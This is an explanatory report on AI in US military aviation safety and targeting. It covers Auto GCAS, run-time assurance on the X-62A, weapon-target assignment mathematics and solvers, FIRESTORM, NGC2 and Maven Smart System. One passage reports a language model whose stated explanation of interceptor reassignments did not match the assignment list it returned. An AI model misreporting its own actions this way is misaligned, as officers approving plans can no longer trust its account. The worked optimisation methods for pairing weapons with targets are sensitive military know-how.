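Lockheed Martin's undated page credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, presumably because it is older, and includes the developer's estimate that the system can prevent 98% of crashes into the ground. Counting a save requires judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is a fairly safe judgement when the pilot was unconscious. Neither page reports how often the system has activated unnecessarily. The F-35 began to receive Auto GCAS in 2019.

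Not every US fighter has Auto GCAS. Marine Corps Times (2024) reported on a Navy pilot who died in the crash of a jet without it. Some aviators who had used the system believed it would have prevented the crash, but the Navy would not say whether its investigation reached the same conclusion.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains why a system with this much power can be acceptable. The paper calls Auto GCAS a "white-box" system, meaning that engineers can inspect how it works, and notes that it uses no neural network. It monitors the human pilot, a "black box" whose behaviour engineers cannot fully verify. Auto GCAS only has to detect whether the jet is about to hit the ground, and it has only one response. Engineers can test that far more thoroughly than a neural network that may command any manoeuvre at any moment.

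### Why a safety pilot is not enough

The most obvious safeguard in these tests is the pilot with a switch, who has to notice a problem, decide that it is serious and act. A dogfight may not leave enough time for that. If the 1,200 miles per hour in AFRL's account was the two jets' closing speed, they would have covered the remaining 2,000 feet in just over a second.

The X-62A team set limits in advance. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. Crossing either limit was a reason to call "knock it off", the standard order to end a practice fight. The company says it aimed for "near-zero" safety violations, but it doesn't say how many occurred.

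Software can enforce limits too. Before the VENOM jets flew with AI, engineers used an F-16 simulator to check that no command from the agent could push the aircraft past its limits (U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*). The X-62A has a "safety trip" system, which AFRL says lets the team change an agent and fly it again within hours. The team can rely on the same protective system each time instead of having to prove that every new version of the agent is safe.

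### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a program simple enough for engineers to verify monitors the commands of a pilot or an AI agent and intervenes when they would lead to danger. Auto GCAS, one example, switches abruptly from the pilot's commands to its own. This is acceptable when a crash is imminent but would be disruptive if an aircraft had to spend several minutes near a limit.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a smoother version, called Guardrails, on the X-62A (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). Guardrails needs a limit, such as the edge of the permitted airspace, and a backup manoeuvre that takes the aircraft to safety, which in these tests was a level 180-degree turn.

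Guardrails works in three steps. It first predicts the path that the jet would follow if it started the backup manoeuvre now. It then finds the point at which that path comes closest to breaking the limit. The margin at that point, *h*, measures how much room is left. (The software also checks that the manoeuvre would end in a safe state, and uses the smaller of the two margins.) Finally, it mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

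$$\text{command} = (1-\lambda)\times\text{pilot} + \lambda\times\text{backup}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}$$

When there is plenty of room, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. As *h* falls to 0, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes over. If *h* becomes negative, λ stays at 1. The constant *β* determines how late and how sharply the backup takes over.

Suppose engineers measure the margin in seconds and set *β* to 0.5. The pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards the boundary, and the backup commands 20 degrees per second away from it. With ten seconds of margin, λ is less than 0.01 and the pilot would notice nothing. With two seconds left, λ is 0.37 and the jet still rolls towards the boundary, but at only 18 degrees per second. With half a second left, λ is 0.78 and the jet rolls away at about 7 degrees per second, although the pilot is still commanding a roll towards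 the boundary.

The tests took place in September 2024 and covered 14 scenarios over five flights. A human rather than an AI agent flew the jet and deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft inside its airspace and between its altitude limits, which in one test were 18,700 and 22,700 feet.

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but the jet exceeded its g-force limit several times, by a fraction of a g. Guardrails limited only the g-force it commanded, and the aircraft overshot the command because its controls behaved in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The researchers suggest a larger margin or a better model. Near the altitude limits, the jet also bobbed up and down as the pilot's commands and the software's alternately prevailed. The team could have reduced this by giving the software more control, but chose to leave more with the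 pilot. The jet also lost speed rapidly in some tests, which the researchers propose to prevent by limiting the angle of the nose.

These faults are minor, but they show that the mathematical guarantee covers only a simplified aircraft, treated as a single point flying in still air. It holds for the real aircraft only as far as that model is accurate. Singletary also runs a company that develops this kind of safety software, so an independent test would be useful.

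A human pilot trying to break the limits is a reasonable stand-in for a badly behaved AI agent, though a learned program might combine commands in ways no pilot would try. In April 2026, the Air Force followed with a test called HAVE HOLIDAYS, which put another company's agent on the X-62A and tested improved safety rules. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, calls the test a success but does not say whether the agent ever reached a limit.

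Run-time assurance also does not check the choice of target. It can keep a jet above 10,000 feet and inside its airspace while the agent on board cues the pilot to fire at the wrong aircraft.

### Approval in stages

Test teams add risk gradually. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) sets out a plan for testing a neural network that flies one aircraft in formation with another. The team first runs every scenario in simulation. In the air, it tests the collision avoidance software with a scripted program flying the aircraft as well as with the neural network, to help distinguish faults in the safety software from faults in the network. The lead aircraft can at first be simulated by a computer or flown by a person in a ground simulator, and later be a real jet. A safety pilot watches throughout.

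The fighter programmes have also tested AI in stages. Shield AI tested its agents in simulation, then on the aircraft's hardware, and then in flight. The X-62A flew defensively before it attacked. Pilots flew the modified VENOM jets in June 2026 to check that the new equipment was safe, and the AI agent took control in July.

This makes each flight safer but does less to establish how reliable any particular agent is. AFRL reports that the X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the flights did not all test the same program. Before an air force could put an agent into service, it would have to leave the software unchanged long enough to measure how often the agent fails.

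## How does software match a target with a weapon?

A force with several weapons and several targets must decide which weapon to fire at which target. The best weapon for one target may do more good against another. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments* traces the basic model to 1958. In that model, a defender with a limited stock of interceptors faces a known number of incoming missiles in a single exchange of fire. The same mathematics works for an attacker.

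### The problem in symbols

The aim is to leave as little of value standing as possible. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, write it as

$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

where:

- *j* stands for any one of the targets.
- *i* stands for any one of the shooters.
- *V*<sub>j</sub> is the value of target *j*, a number for how much the force wants to destroy it.
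- *p*<sub>ij</sub> is the chance that shooter *i* destroys target *j* if it fires at it.
- *x*<sub>ij</sub> is the decision. It equals 1 if shooter *i* fires at target *j*, and 0 if it does not. Each shooter fires at exactly one target.

The symbol ∏ means "multiply for every shooter", and ∑ means "add up for every target". The chance that a target survives one shot is 1 − *p*. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so a shooter that fires elsewhere does not change the product. The product is the chance that the target survives everything fired at it. Multiplying this chance by the target's value and adding up the results for all targets gives the expected surviving value, which is the average value that would survive if the same exchange took place many times.

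Multiplying the chances assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is often false. If two batteries fire at the same wrong coordinates, both will miss, even though the second shot raises the calculated chance of a hit.

### A worked example

Suppose target 1 is a missile launcher worth 10 points and target 2 is a radar truck worth 6. Shooter A is a rocket battery and shooter B is a howitzer, with these chances of success:

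| | Target 1 (value 10) | Target 2 (value 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Shooter A | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Shooter B | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A hurried planner might start with the best single pair, A against target 1, which removes an expected 8 points. B then takes target 2, leaving an expected surviving value of 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.8. Firing both A and B at target 1 leaves the same expected value, 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 6 = 6.8.

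The best plan sends A against target 2 and B against target 1, which leaves 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8. A is the better shooter against both targets, but using A instead of B gains only 2 points at target 1 and 3 points at target 2. (The only other plan, with both firing at target 2, leaves 11.44.)

This answer depends on numbers that nobody knows exactly. If A's real chance against target 2 is below about 0.53, the hurried plan was better. If the commander values target 2 at 4 points instead of 6, the best plan is to fire both weapons at target 1.

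Now suppose that target 1 is a farm truck that an image-recognition model mistook for a launcher. The software's inputs have not changed, so it still sends B against the truck and still calculates 5.8. That assignment is optimal for those inputs, and nothing in the output would look unusual. But B has a 60% chance of destroying a civilian truck, along with anyone inside it, and a shot that could have gone to the radar is wasted. In 2026, a misidentified target led to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

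The basic formula has no term for civilian harm and no option to hold fire. Pytlak and colleagues point out that no real force fires everything it has, and they suggest adding the cost of each weapon to the sum. A force could treat expected civilian harm in the same way, but the software would then trade that harm against military value. To avoid this, the force could forbid certain shots outright.

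### Why large cases are hard

The example has four possible plans. With 20 shooters and 20 targets, there are 20<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>26</sup>. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need around three billion years to check them all.

Weapon-target assignment is hard because the value of each shot depends on the others, not just because there are many possible pairings. B's shot at target 1 removes an expected 6 points if B fires alone, but only 1.2 if A fires at it too. If the values were independent, the Hungarian algorithm, a method from 1955, could quickly find the best set of one-to-one pairings. The dependence makes the problem NP-complete, a class of problems for which nobody has found a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. In 2007, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported that no exact method could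 handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets.

That is no longer true. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, solved problems with 10,000 targets and weapons on a laptop. Their method works with packages of shooters instead of single pairings. For the example above, the packages are:

| Shooters in the package | Value left at target 1 | Value left at target 2 |
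|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| A | 2 | 1.8 |
| B | 4 | 4.8 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 1.44 |

The solver chooses one package for each target so that it uses every shooter once. Here it chooses B for target 1 and A for target 2, which again gives 4 + 1.8 = 5.8. The values in the table already include the multiplication, so the solver only has to add them.

Each extra shooter doubles the number of possible packages, so 20 shooters give more than a million for every target. The solver therefore starts with a few packages and finds the best plan they allow. It then assigns each shooter a value based on how useful that shooter would be elsewhere, and looks for new packages that would contribute more than the combined value of their shooters. When it can find no more, it has considered every package that matters without listing them all. Sometimes the plan includes half of one package and half of another,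 which no battery can carry out, so the solver splits the problem into cases and tries again.

Pytlak and colleagues ran a version of this method on a desktop computer with artificial test problems. It assigned 10,000 weapons to 10,000 targets in about three minutes. The ratio of weapons to targets greatly affected the solving time. With 5,000 targets, the solver took 22 seconds to assign 5,000 weapons but almost 20 minutes to assign 7,500. One of its shortcuts means the answer is not guaranteed to be the best possible, though it is typically very close.

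Few headquarters would ever have thousands of weapons to assign at once. In the same tests, a problem with 100 weapons and 200 targets took about 0.03 seconds to solve. Computing speed should therefore no longer limit a real force in a single exchange of fire, and the quality of the inputs matters more.

### Firing in rounds

The problem described so far assumes that all shooters fire once, at the same time. In practice, forces often fire, look at the result and fire again. Researchers call this the dynamic version of the problem. Looking before firing again avoids wasting a second shot on a target that the first one destroyed.

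An exact solution would need a plan for every combination of targets that might survive. With 100 targets there are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. The program by Pytlak and colleagues instead plans all the remaining rounds, carries out only the first, checks which targets survived, and then plans again.

With 400 weapons and 400 targets, firing everything at once left surviving targets worth an average of 2,458 points in total. Firing the same weapons over three rounds reduced that to about 1,300. Around 40 targets survived in both cases, but those that survived the three rounds were worth less. With 20 weapons and 80 targets, firing in rounds made almost no difference, presumably because there weren't enough weapons to fire at any target twice.

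These gains would probably be smaller in real use. After each round, the program received an exact list of the targets it had destroyed, whereas a real first damage assessment is rarely that clear. No new targets appeared during the tests, even though Pytlak and colleagues study the dynamic version partly because new targets can arrive.

### Where learning enters

A program can solve all of this without machine learning. But the formula needs numbers, and learned models can supply some of them:

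| Part of the problem | What a learned model might do | What people or fixed rules do |
|---|---|---|
| The list of targets | Label objects in images | An analyst confirms or rejects each label |
| Value, *V* | Estimate how dangerous a target is | The commander sets priorities |
| Chance of success, *p* | Predict it from simulated or past firings | Specialists look it up in weapons data |
| Permitted pairings | Usually nothing | Rules on range, ammunition, friendly positions and protected places |
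| The search for a plan | Produce a fast approximate answer | An optimiser searches by calculation |

In air defence, for example, Pytlak and colleagues describe models that classify an incoming object as a drone, a fighter or a missile, and others that infer its intent from its path. Both results affect *V*, so an error in either carries through the rest of the calculation.

A fixed rule sets *x* to 0 for a forbidden pairing. Suppose friendly troops are close to target 2, and a rule bars the rocket battery from firing near them. The best remaining plan in the worked example is worse, with an expected surviving value of 6.8 instead of 5.8. The software will follow the rule however much worse the plan becomes. A low *V* for target 2 would be weaker protection, because the software could still assign the battery to it if no better pairing were available. Engineers can also read and test a fixed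 rule, but it fails if the troops' position is missing from the data or out of date.

Rules also affect the choice of solver. Pytlak and colleagues found that new constraints are much harder to add with the fastest solver. They are easy to add with a slower one, which replaces the curved part of the formula with short straight lines and still solved every problem in one standard test set in under two seconds. A force that needs many safety rules would probably be better off with the slower solver.

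### Learned solvers

Some researchers have replaced the search with a learned program. Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike*, simulated up to 20 hypersonic missiles attacking up to 12 targets. The missiles could detect their targets only in the last 8 to 16 seconds of flight, so the program had to assign targets almost immediately.

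One neural network takes as input a grid with a row for each missile and a column for each target. Each cell records whether the missile can reach the target, how long it would take and how valuable the target appears to be. The network assigns each missile a target, a simulator then runs the strike, and the network's reward is the total value of the targets destroyed.

Across 30,000 simulated strikes, the network destroyed 89% to 94% as much value as a conventional optimiser, depending on the conditions. A simple rule of thumb destroyed 56% to 82% as much. On average, the network took about 1.5 milliseconds and the optimiser about two seconds, though the optimiser took over a minute in one case.

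Newer optimisers have removed most of that advantage. The method that Pytlak and colleagues tested took about 5 milliseconds on a standard problem with 20 weapons and 10 targets. The learned program was a thousand times faster than the older optimiser but is perhaps only three times faster than this one, and its answers are still somewhat worse. The comparison is rough because the computers and test problems differed.

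Two of the tests by Gaudet and colleagues are more useful for judging what can go wrong. In one, doubling the chance that a missile would misjudge a target's value by one grade reduced the value destroyed by only 1% or 2%. In the other, the defenders concentrated their fire on missiles heading for the most valuable targets. Neither the network nor the optimiser had this information, and both destroyed about a quarter less value. Part of that loss came from a stronger defence overall, as the share of missiles intercepted rose from 63% to 70%. Even so, a false assumption about *p* reduced the value destroyed by far more than the difference between the two solvers. Neither test included objects that were not targets.

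In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center used a language model to assign interceptors to targets. They simulated ten interceptors defending three sites against ten incoming targets. Their program periodically sent GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the distances, speeds, threat levels and priorities, along with the previous assignment. The model returned a list of ten numbers assigning each interceptor to a target. Ordinary software checked the list, and a conventional solver took over after repeated errors or delays. Each query took one or two seconds. The interceptors stopped all ten targets. Conventional methods performed about as well, though the researchers give no figures for the comparison.

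This is weak evidence that a language model can match weapons with targets, because the test used only one scenario and the targets did not try to evade. The first assignment could come from the Hungarian algorithm, and the prompt included an instruction to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better, so the model may have had little to do except repeat a good answer.

Autenrieb and Ostermann also say their method makes the decisions easier to interpret. But in the sample reply they print, two interceptors have been reassigned according to the model's explanation, while its list of numbers is identical to the previous assignment. The sample may be only an illustration, but if a real system did this, an officer who read only the explanation would approve a plan different from the one described.

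### FIRESTORM at Project Convergence

On 23 September 2020, the US Army demonstrated target-shooter pairing with live weapons at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. It was the conclusion of the first Project Convergence, an annual series of Army experiments in linking sensors to shooters. The pairing software was FIRESTORM (Fires Synchronization to Optimize Responses in Multi-Domain Operations), which Army engineers in New Jersey had been developing for a couple of years.

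C4ISRNet describes one engagement in which satellites photographed the battlefield and sent the images to a ground station in Washington State. There, a program called Prometheus combined the data and picked out possible targets, which appeared on a digital map. FIRESTORM recommended a long-range cannon based on the terrain, the available weapons, their proximity and the number of other threats. Operators approved the choice, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometres away. Finding the target and sending the order took less time than the shell's flight.

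FIRESTORM also checked that units were not needlessly firing at the same target, which operators would otherwise have had to sort out by phone.

Prometheus was probably the weakest part of this chain. An Army official told C4ISRNet that its accuracy was still improving, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm what it had found.

FIRESTORM may have been fairly simple, although Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, called it a "computer brain". AFCEA's *FIRESTORM AI System Prepares for Joint Role* (2021) quotes the program's manager, Ketula Patel, as saying that it used a decision tree, a set of branching questions such as whether a gun is in range. In 2020 the tree had only one decision point. Engineers can write such a tree by hand or have a computer learn it from data, and Patel did not say which they had done.

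### What the human had to confirm

Coffman told Breaking Defense, in *A Slew To A Kill*, that the Army required a person to confirm that a detected force was an enemy or a threat before anyone fired. On vehicles with a remotely controlled gun, FIRESTORM's signals could swing the gun towards the target, but a soldier had to look through the sights and pull the trigger.

This safeguard is stronger for some weapons than for others. A gunner looking through the sights can notice that what the software labeled a launcher is a farm truck. An artillery crew never sees its target, so the person who approves the mission may be judging the target with no evidence beyond the image and label that the software supplied.

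### From 20 minutes to 20 seconds

The Army wanted to cut the time from detecting a target to ordering a weapon to fire from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Officials told C4ISRNet that they had done it, though the result depended on the quality of the network and the number of links the data had to cross. Roque (2020), who watched the demonstration for the defence publisher Janes, wrote that the Army had "seemingly achieved" the goal. But there were several misfires, and observers began to ask whether the network had caused them.

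Coffman told Breaking Defense that the Army was still collecting the data for an exact number, and other accounts give different figures. AFCEA reported in 2021 that FIRESTORM took 32 seconds, compared with almost 20 minutes for older technology to relay data back to the troops, though that may not be the same measurement. None of these accounts includes the number of engagements measured or how much of the time a person spent approving the shot.

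The headline figure combines two kinds of savings from the original 20 minutes. Sending coordinates automatically instead of reading them out over the phone saves time and probably prevents mistakes. Looking at an image for five seconds instead of five minutes also saves time, but it removes a check. If the whole process takes 20 seconds, the person has only part of that time to decide whether the target is real.

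FIRESTORM's speed also doesn't show whether it chose well. Patel said that the team had no figures yet on the quality of the program's pairings and would produce them from simulations in fiscal year 2022. Soldiers were due to use FIRESTORM for the first time at the 2021 event.

### Fire Weaver

The Israeli company Rafael sells a similar system called Fire Weaver. A US Army platoon tried it at Fort Benning, Georgia, after half a day's training, according to DefenseMirror's *U.S. Army Assesses Rafael’s AI-Enabled Fire Weaver Sensor-to-Shooter System* (2021). The article reads much like company material. It says the soldiers struck targets in seconds where they would traditionally have needed minutes or longer, but gives no measurements or error rate.

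Fire Weaver and FIRESTORM both run alongside existing military software, put targets on a shared map and recommend a shooter. Fire Weaver also marks targets in the soldiers' sights, so that the person who spots a target and the person who fires can see the same point. It is designed to work without GPS. Its pairings follow rules that the commander sets in advance, which suggests that the "AI" in the matching step is closer to the fixed rules in the table above than to a learned solver.

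DefenseMirror describes Fire Weaver as having a human *on* the loop for lethal decisions. Taken literally, this would mean that the system fires unless someone stops it, whereas FIRESTORM needed approval first. But in the trial the soldiers operated the sensors and weapons themselves, so the article may be using the term loosely.

Fire Weaver was further along than FIRESTORM. In early 2020, Rafael won a contract from Israel's defence ministry to supply Fire Weaver to the army's ground divisions. A year later, FIRESTORM was still a research project.

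### What became of FIRESTORM?

The Army's plans for FIRESTORM changed several times. In 2020, Coffman described it as linking sensors and shooters in a division or smaller unit. A year later, Patel said it could serve everyone from a single tank commander to a joint task force, a headquarters that directs several services. It was not yet a formal acquisition programme.

By January 2023, FIRESTORM's role had narrowed. Graham (2023), in *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires*, describes it as a system for brigades and smaller units. Above that level, the Army planned to use a new joint targeting system and updated versions of AFATDS, the software its artillery already used to direct fire. Graham does not mention the results that Patel had promised, and FIRESTORM's later history is unclear.

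In May 2025, the Artillery Execution Suite, a planned replacement for AFATDS, sent an order to a rocket launcher, which carried out the mission without firing a live rocket, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's developing Artillery Execution Suite completes first end-to-end fires thread*. This tested whether the order reached the launcher, but not whether software had chosen the right one.

### Next Generation Command and Control

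The Army's main effort is now Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which is much broader than FIRESTORM. It is meant to replace separate systems for artillery, supplies and airspace with one shared pool of data. NGC2 has four layers: computers, communications links, data and applications. Software that pairs targets with shooters would be one application among many, and it would depend on the other three layers. (Maven Smart System also ranks strike options.)

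In July 2025 the Army chose a team led by the defence company Anduril to build a prototype (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). The 4th Infantry Division tested it, while the 25th Infantry Division, which trains for the Pacific, tried its own version and worked on the link to the guns. According to Soldier Systems, the 25th sent fire missions over a private 5G network, with satellite radios as a backup. Such a backup would help with the kind of network trouble that observers suspected at Yuma.

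### The September 2025 memo

Seven weeks after the award, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official, signed a highly critical internal memo about the prototype. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reported that the memo described "fundamental security" problems. According to ExecutiveGov, the memo also said that the Army lacked the visibility and control to keep the platform secure, and that capabilities were being added in a rush without proper oversight.

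*Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, on the news-summary site Particle.news, reports that any authorised user could see all the data, the system kept no record of what users did, and several applications from outside companies had serious vulnerabilities.

These security faults don't affect how well an algorithm chooses a weapon, but they could still lead to a bad strike. An intruder who could alter a target's coordinates or a friendly unit's position would not need to tamper with the pairing software, which would run correctly on the false data. Without a record of activity, investigators would also struggle to find out who had changed what, or to rerun the software on the inputs it had at the time.

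The Army and the companies say the memo is out of date. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army says it has dealt with the risks. Particle.news reports that the Army's chief information officer said the team had fixed most of the problems within days or weeks, although one application still needed work. Palantir said the assessment had found no vulnerabilities in its platform. The memo described an early prototype, and finding such faults is one reason to build a prototype. But the assurances come from the organisations responsible for the system, and the Army has not published a follow-up assessment.

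### From prototype to fielding

In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, working with Palantir, to provide the shared data layer. Breaking Defense (2026) called this the first major contract beyond the prototype. The following month, the Army tested NGC2 for ten days in the Mojave Desert at Project Convergence Capstone 6. The event involved about 10,000 people, 90 technologies and a dedicated opposing force, according to *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026).

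Army officials then declared NGC2 "ready to scale". Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, more cautiously called it "functional but not optimized". *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that officials also admitted some hardware had trouble in the heat. None of these accounts includes the number of targets the system paired with weapons during the test, or how often an officer rejected its recommendation.

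"Ready to scale" currently describes mostly the underlying equipment. In September 2026, III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving only the computers and communications links, with the data and application layers to follow. I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, was due to receive all four layers, starting with software in October.

Many of the applications are still in development. In mid-October the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build them, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026). A week later, the head of the Army organisation responsible for fielding NGC2 said the timetable would depend on funding, according to *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026).

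## What does the US military use Maven Smart System for?

US forces use Maven Smart System to find targets, choose which units or weapons will attack them, and order the strikes. They relied on it in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They also use it for work unrelated to targeting, such as budgeting.

### The programme and the software

People often use "Maven" to mean either the Maven Smart System or Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began with a narrow aim. The journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that the programme's first chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, chose computer vision as a project that could demonstrate the future of war. Google was an early partner. More than 3,000 Google workers signed a letter opposing the work, according to Democracy Now!, and the company withdrew in 2018. Palantir, which specialises in combining data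 from many sources, took over.

Maven Smart System, one product of that programme, is the map-based software on which people see possible targets and act on them. The vision models that detect trucks and launchers are separate products that feed their detections into it. Under a 2022 arrangement described by CSIS, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, produced vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the software's licences. An error blamed on Maven could therefore come from a model that mislabelled a truck or from Palantir's software putting a correct label in the wrong place, and different people would have to fix each fault.

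### One target on the screen

The table shows how the US military might use Maven Smart System after a drone films a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher. The approval step comes from US targeting doctrine, and the other steps come mostly from CSIS's account of the software and its public demonstrations.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Puts video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and friendly positions on one map | Decides where to look |
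| Detect | Draws a yellow box around the truck and labels it | Nothing yet |
| Validate | Shows the label with the image | Confirms or rejects the label |
| Compare options | Ranks shooters by time to strike, distance and fuel | Picks one |
| Approve | Shows the proposed strike | A commander or delegated officer approves or rejects it |
| Strike | Sends the order | The crew carries it out |
| Assess | Shows new images of the site | Judges whether the strike worked |

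Much of the time Maven saves is time analysts used to spend gathering data. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, fed the software from 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's book. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Before Maven, analysts compared the output of disconnected systems, sometimes on printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor has said that they spent 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. Those figures are an insider's impression. Saving this time need not reduce scrutiny, because an analyst who no longer has to fetch the radar data has more time to study it.

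Faster validation of the objects Maven identifies can remove a check that every later step depends on. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Maven identified objects less accurately than human analysts did in 2024 tests. Analysts can use Maven's shared map to check an identification by comparing the video with radar or intercepted signals from the same spot. The demonstrations don't show how often busy analysts do that.

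*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven also generates courses of action, covering the direction of attack and the munitions. In a demonstration, Stanley narrowed a list of possible targets to one car in a car park. An article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026) quotes him describing what happens after a detection as "left click, right click, left click."

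Stanley said that people had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. That was slow and probably introduced copying errors. But each handover may also have given someone a chance to question the target, and a single screen removes some of those chances along with the errors.

CSIS's account of the demonstrations includes no step between choosing a shooter and ordering the strike. It is unclear whether staff estimate civilian harm and do the legal review inside Maven or elsewhere.

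### What a language model adds

Besides vision models for detection, Maven has a large language model that users can question in ordinary English. Palantir connects the model to Maven through software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). Until 2026, the model was Anthropic's Claude.

CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that list several tools of this kind. Maven Threads lets people analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets users build functions around a language model without writing code. Another feature helps staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, a process known to be slow.

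A demonstration Palantir published in 2023 suggests how this might work in battle. In an invented scenario, an analyst asked an AI assistant about the enemy, received information and proposed courses of action, and moved a plan forward in the same window. With the truck, an analyst might ask which of yesterday's suspected launchers have moved, or ask for three ways to attack them.

An analyst can check a yellow box by comparing it with the picture underneath. A language model's summary of 3,000 detections is harder to check, because checking it fully means going back through the detections, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

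An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, which would be a fiftyfold gain overall. CSIS does not report what the official timed or how, so the claim is better evidence of enthusiasm inside the agency than of speed.

Little has been published about how US forces used Claude in the war, and no public record shows officers' prompts or Claude's outputs. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post's sources, reported that Claude was part of Maven while the system provided "real-time targeting and target prioritization" in Iran. Klare writes that commanders can have the combined system list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Klare describes what the system can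 do but gives no figures for how often staff used it that way.

### Scarlet Dragon

In the Scarlet Dragon exercises run by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. CSIS cites it as the most striking public measure of Maven's effect.

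Many regarded the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history, so it was a demanding standard. But it was fighting a war, while the 20-person cell was in an exercise, where targeting mistakes kill nobody and the enemy does only what the organisers planned. Drones, networks and computers also improved in the two decades between the cells, so AI doesn't account for the whole hundredfold difference in staff. The staff count also excludes people elsewhere who train the models, connect the data feeds and maintain the software.

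"Performance" is also vague and, as with FIRESTORM, speed alone would not show that the cell chose well. The finding is still impressive for a commander short of staff. It supports the claim that Maven lets far fewer people run a targeting process, but it does not show that they run it equally well.

### The war with Iran

According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which the US called Operation Epic Fury. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

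Klare reports that the White House's count includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. These categories cover less than 40% of the total. The White House said every target was a legitimate military one, while the New York Times and other news media reported that civilian sites had been destroyed.

Comparisons with earlier wars differ widely, possibly because they use different baselines. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write that the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither figure isolates the software's contribution, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and how many targets planners have ready.

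Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has given two sets of figures for how many people and how much time the planning takes. In March 2026, in an interview replayed by Democracy Now!, he said that about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, while in Iran one person had handled twice as many in two weeks. By October, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, he was saying that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours.

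Sankar may have been describing different tasks, such as developing a whole target list and scheduling a day's strikes. He also works for the company that sells the software. If the October figure of four hours for 1,000 strikes is even roughly right, it works out to about 14 seconds per strike. That might be enough to confirm a shooter and a time. It is far too little to check whether a building is still a barracks, so either other people had already checked the targets or nobody checked them properly.

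The Pentagon wants to speed up targeting. Kane and Chaudhry report that people in Project Maven now talk about 5,000 targets in a single day, and that intelligence officials have a public goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour. If a cell the size of the one in Scarlet Dragon split those 1,000 decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Did the software choose the targets?

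To say that AI "helped strike" 13,000 targets can mean several things:

| Where the target came from | What the software did |
|---|---|
| A vision model detected something that nobody had listed | Proposed the target |
| The site was already in a database, and the software put it on a list or moved it up | Chose among known sites |
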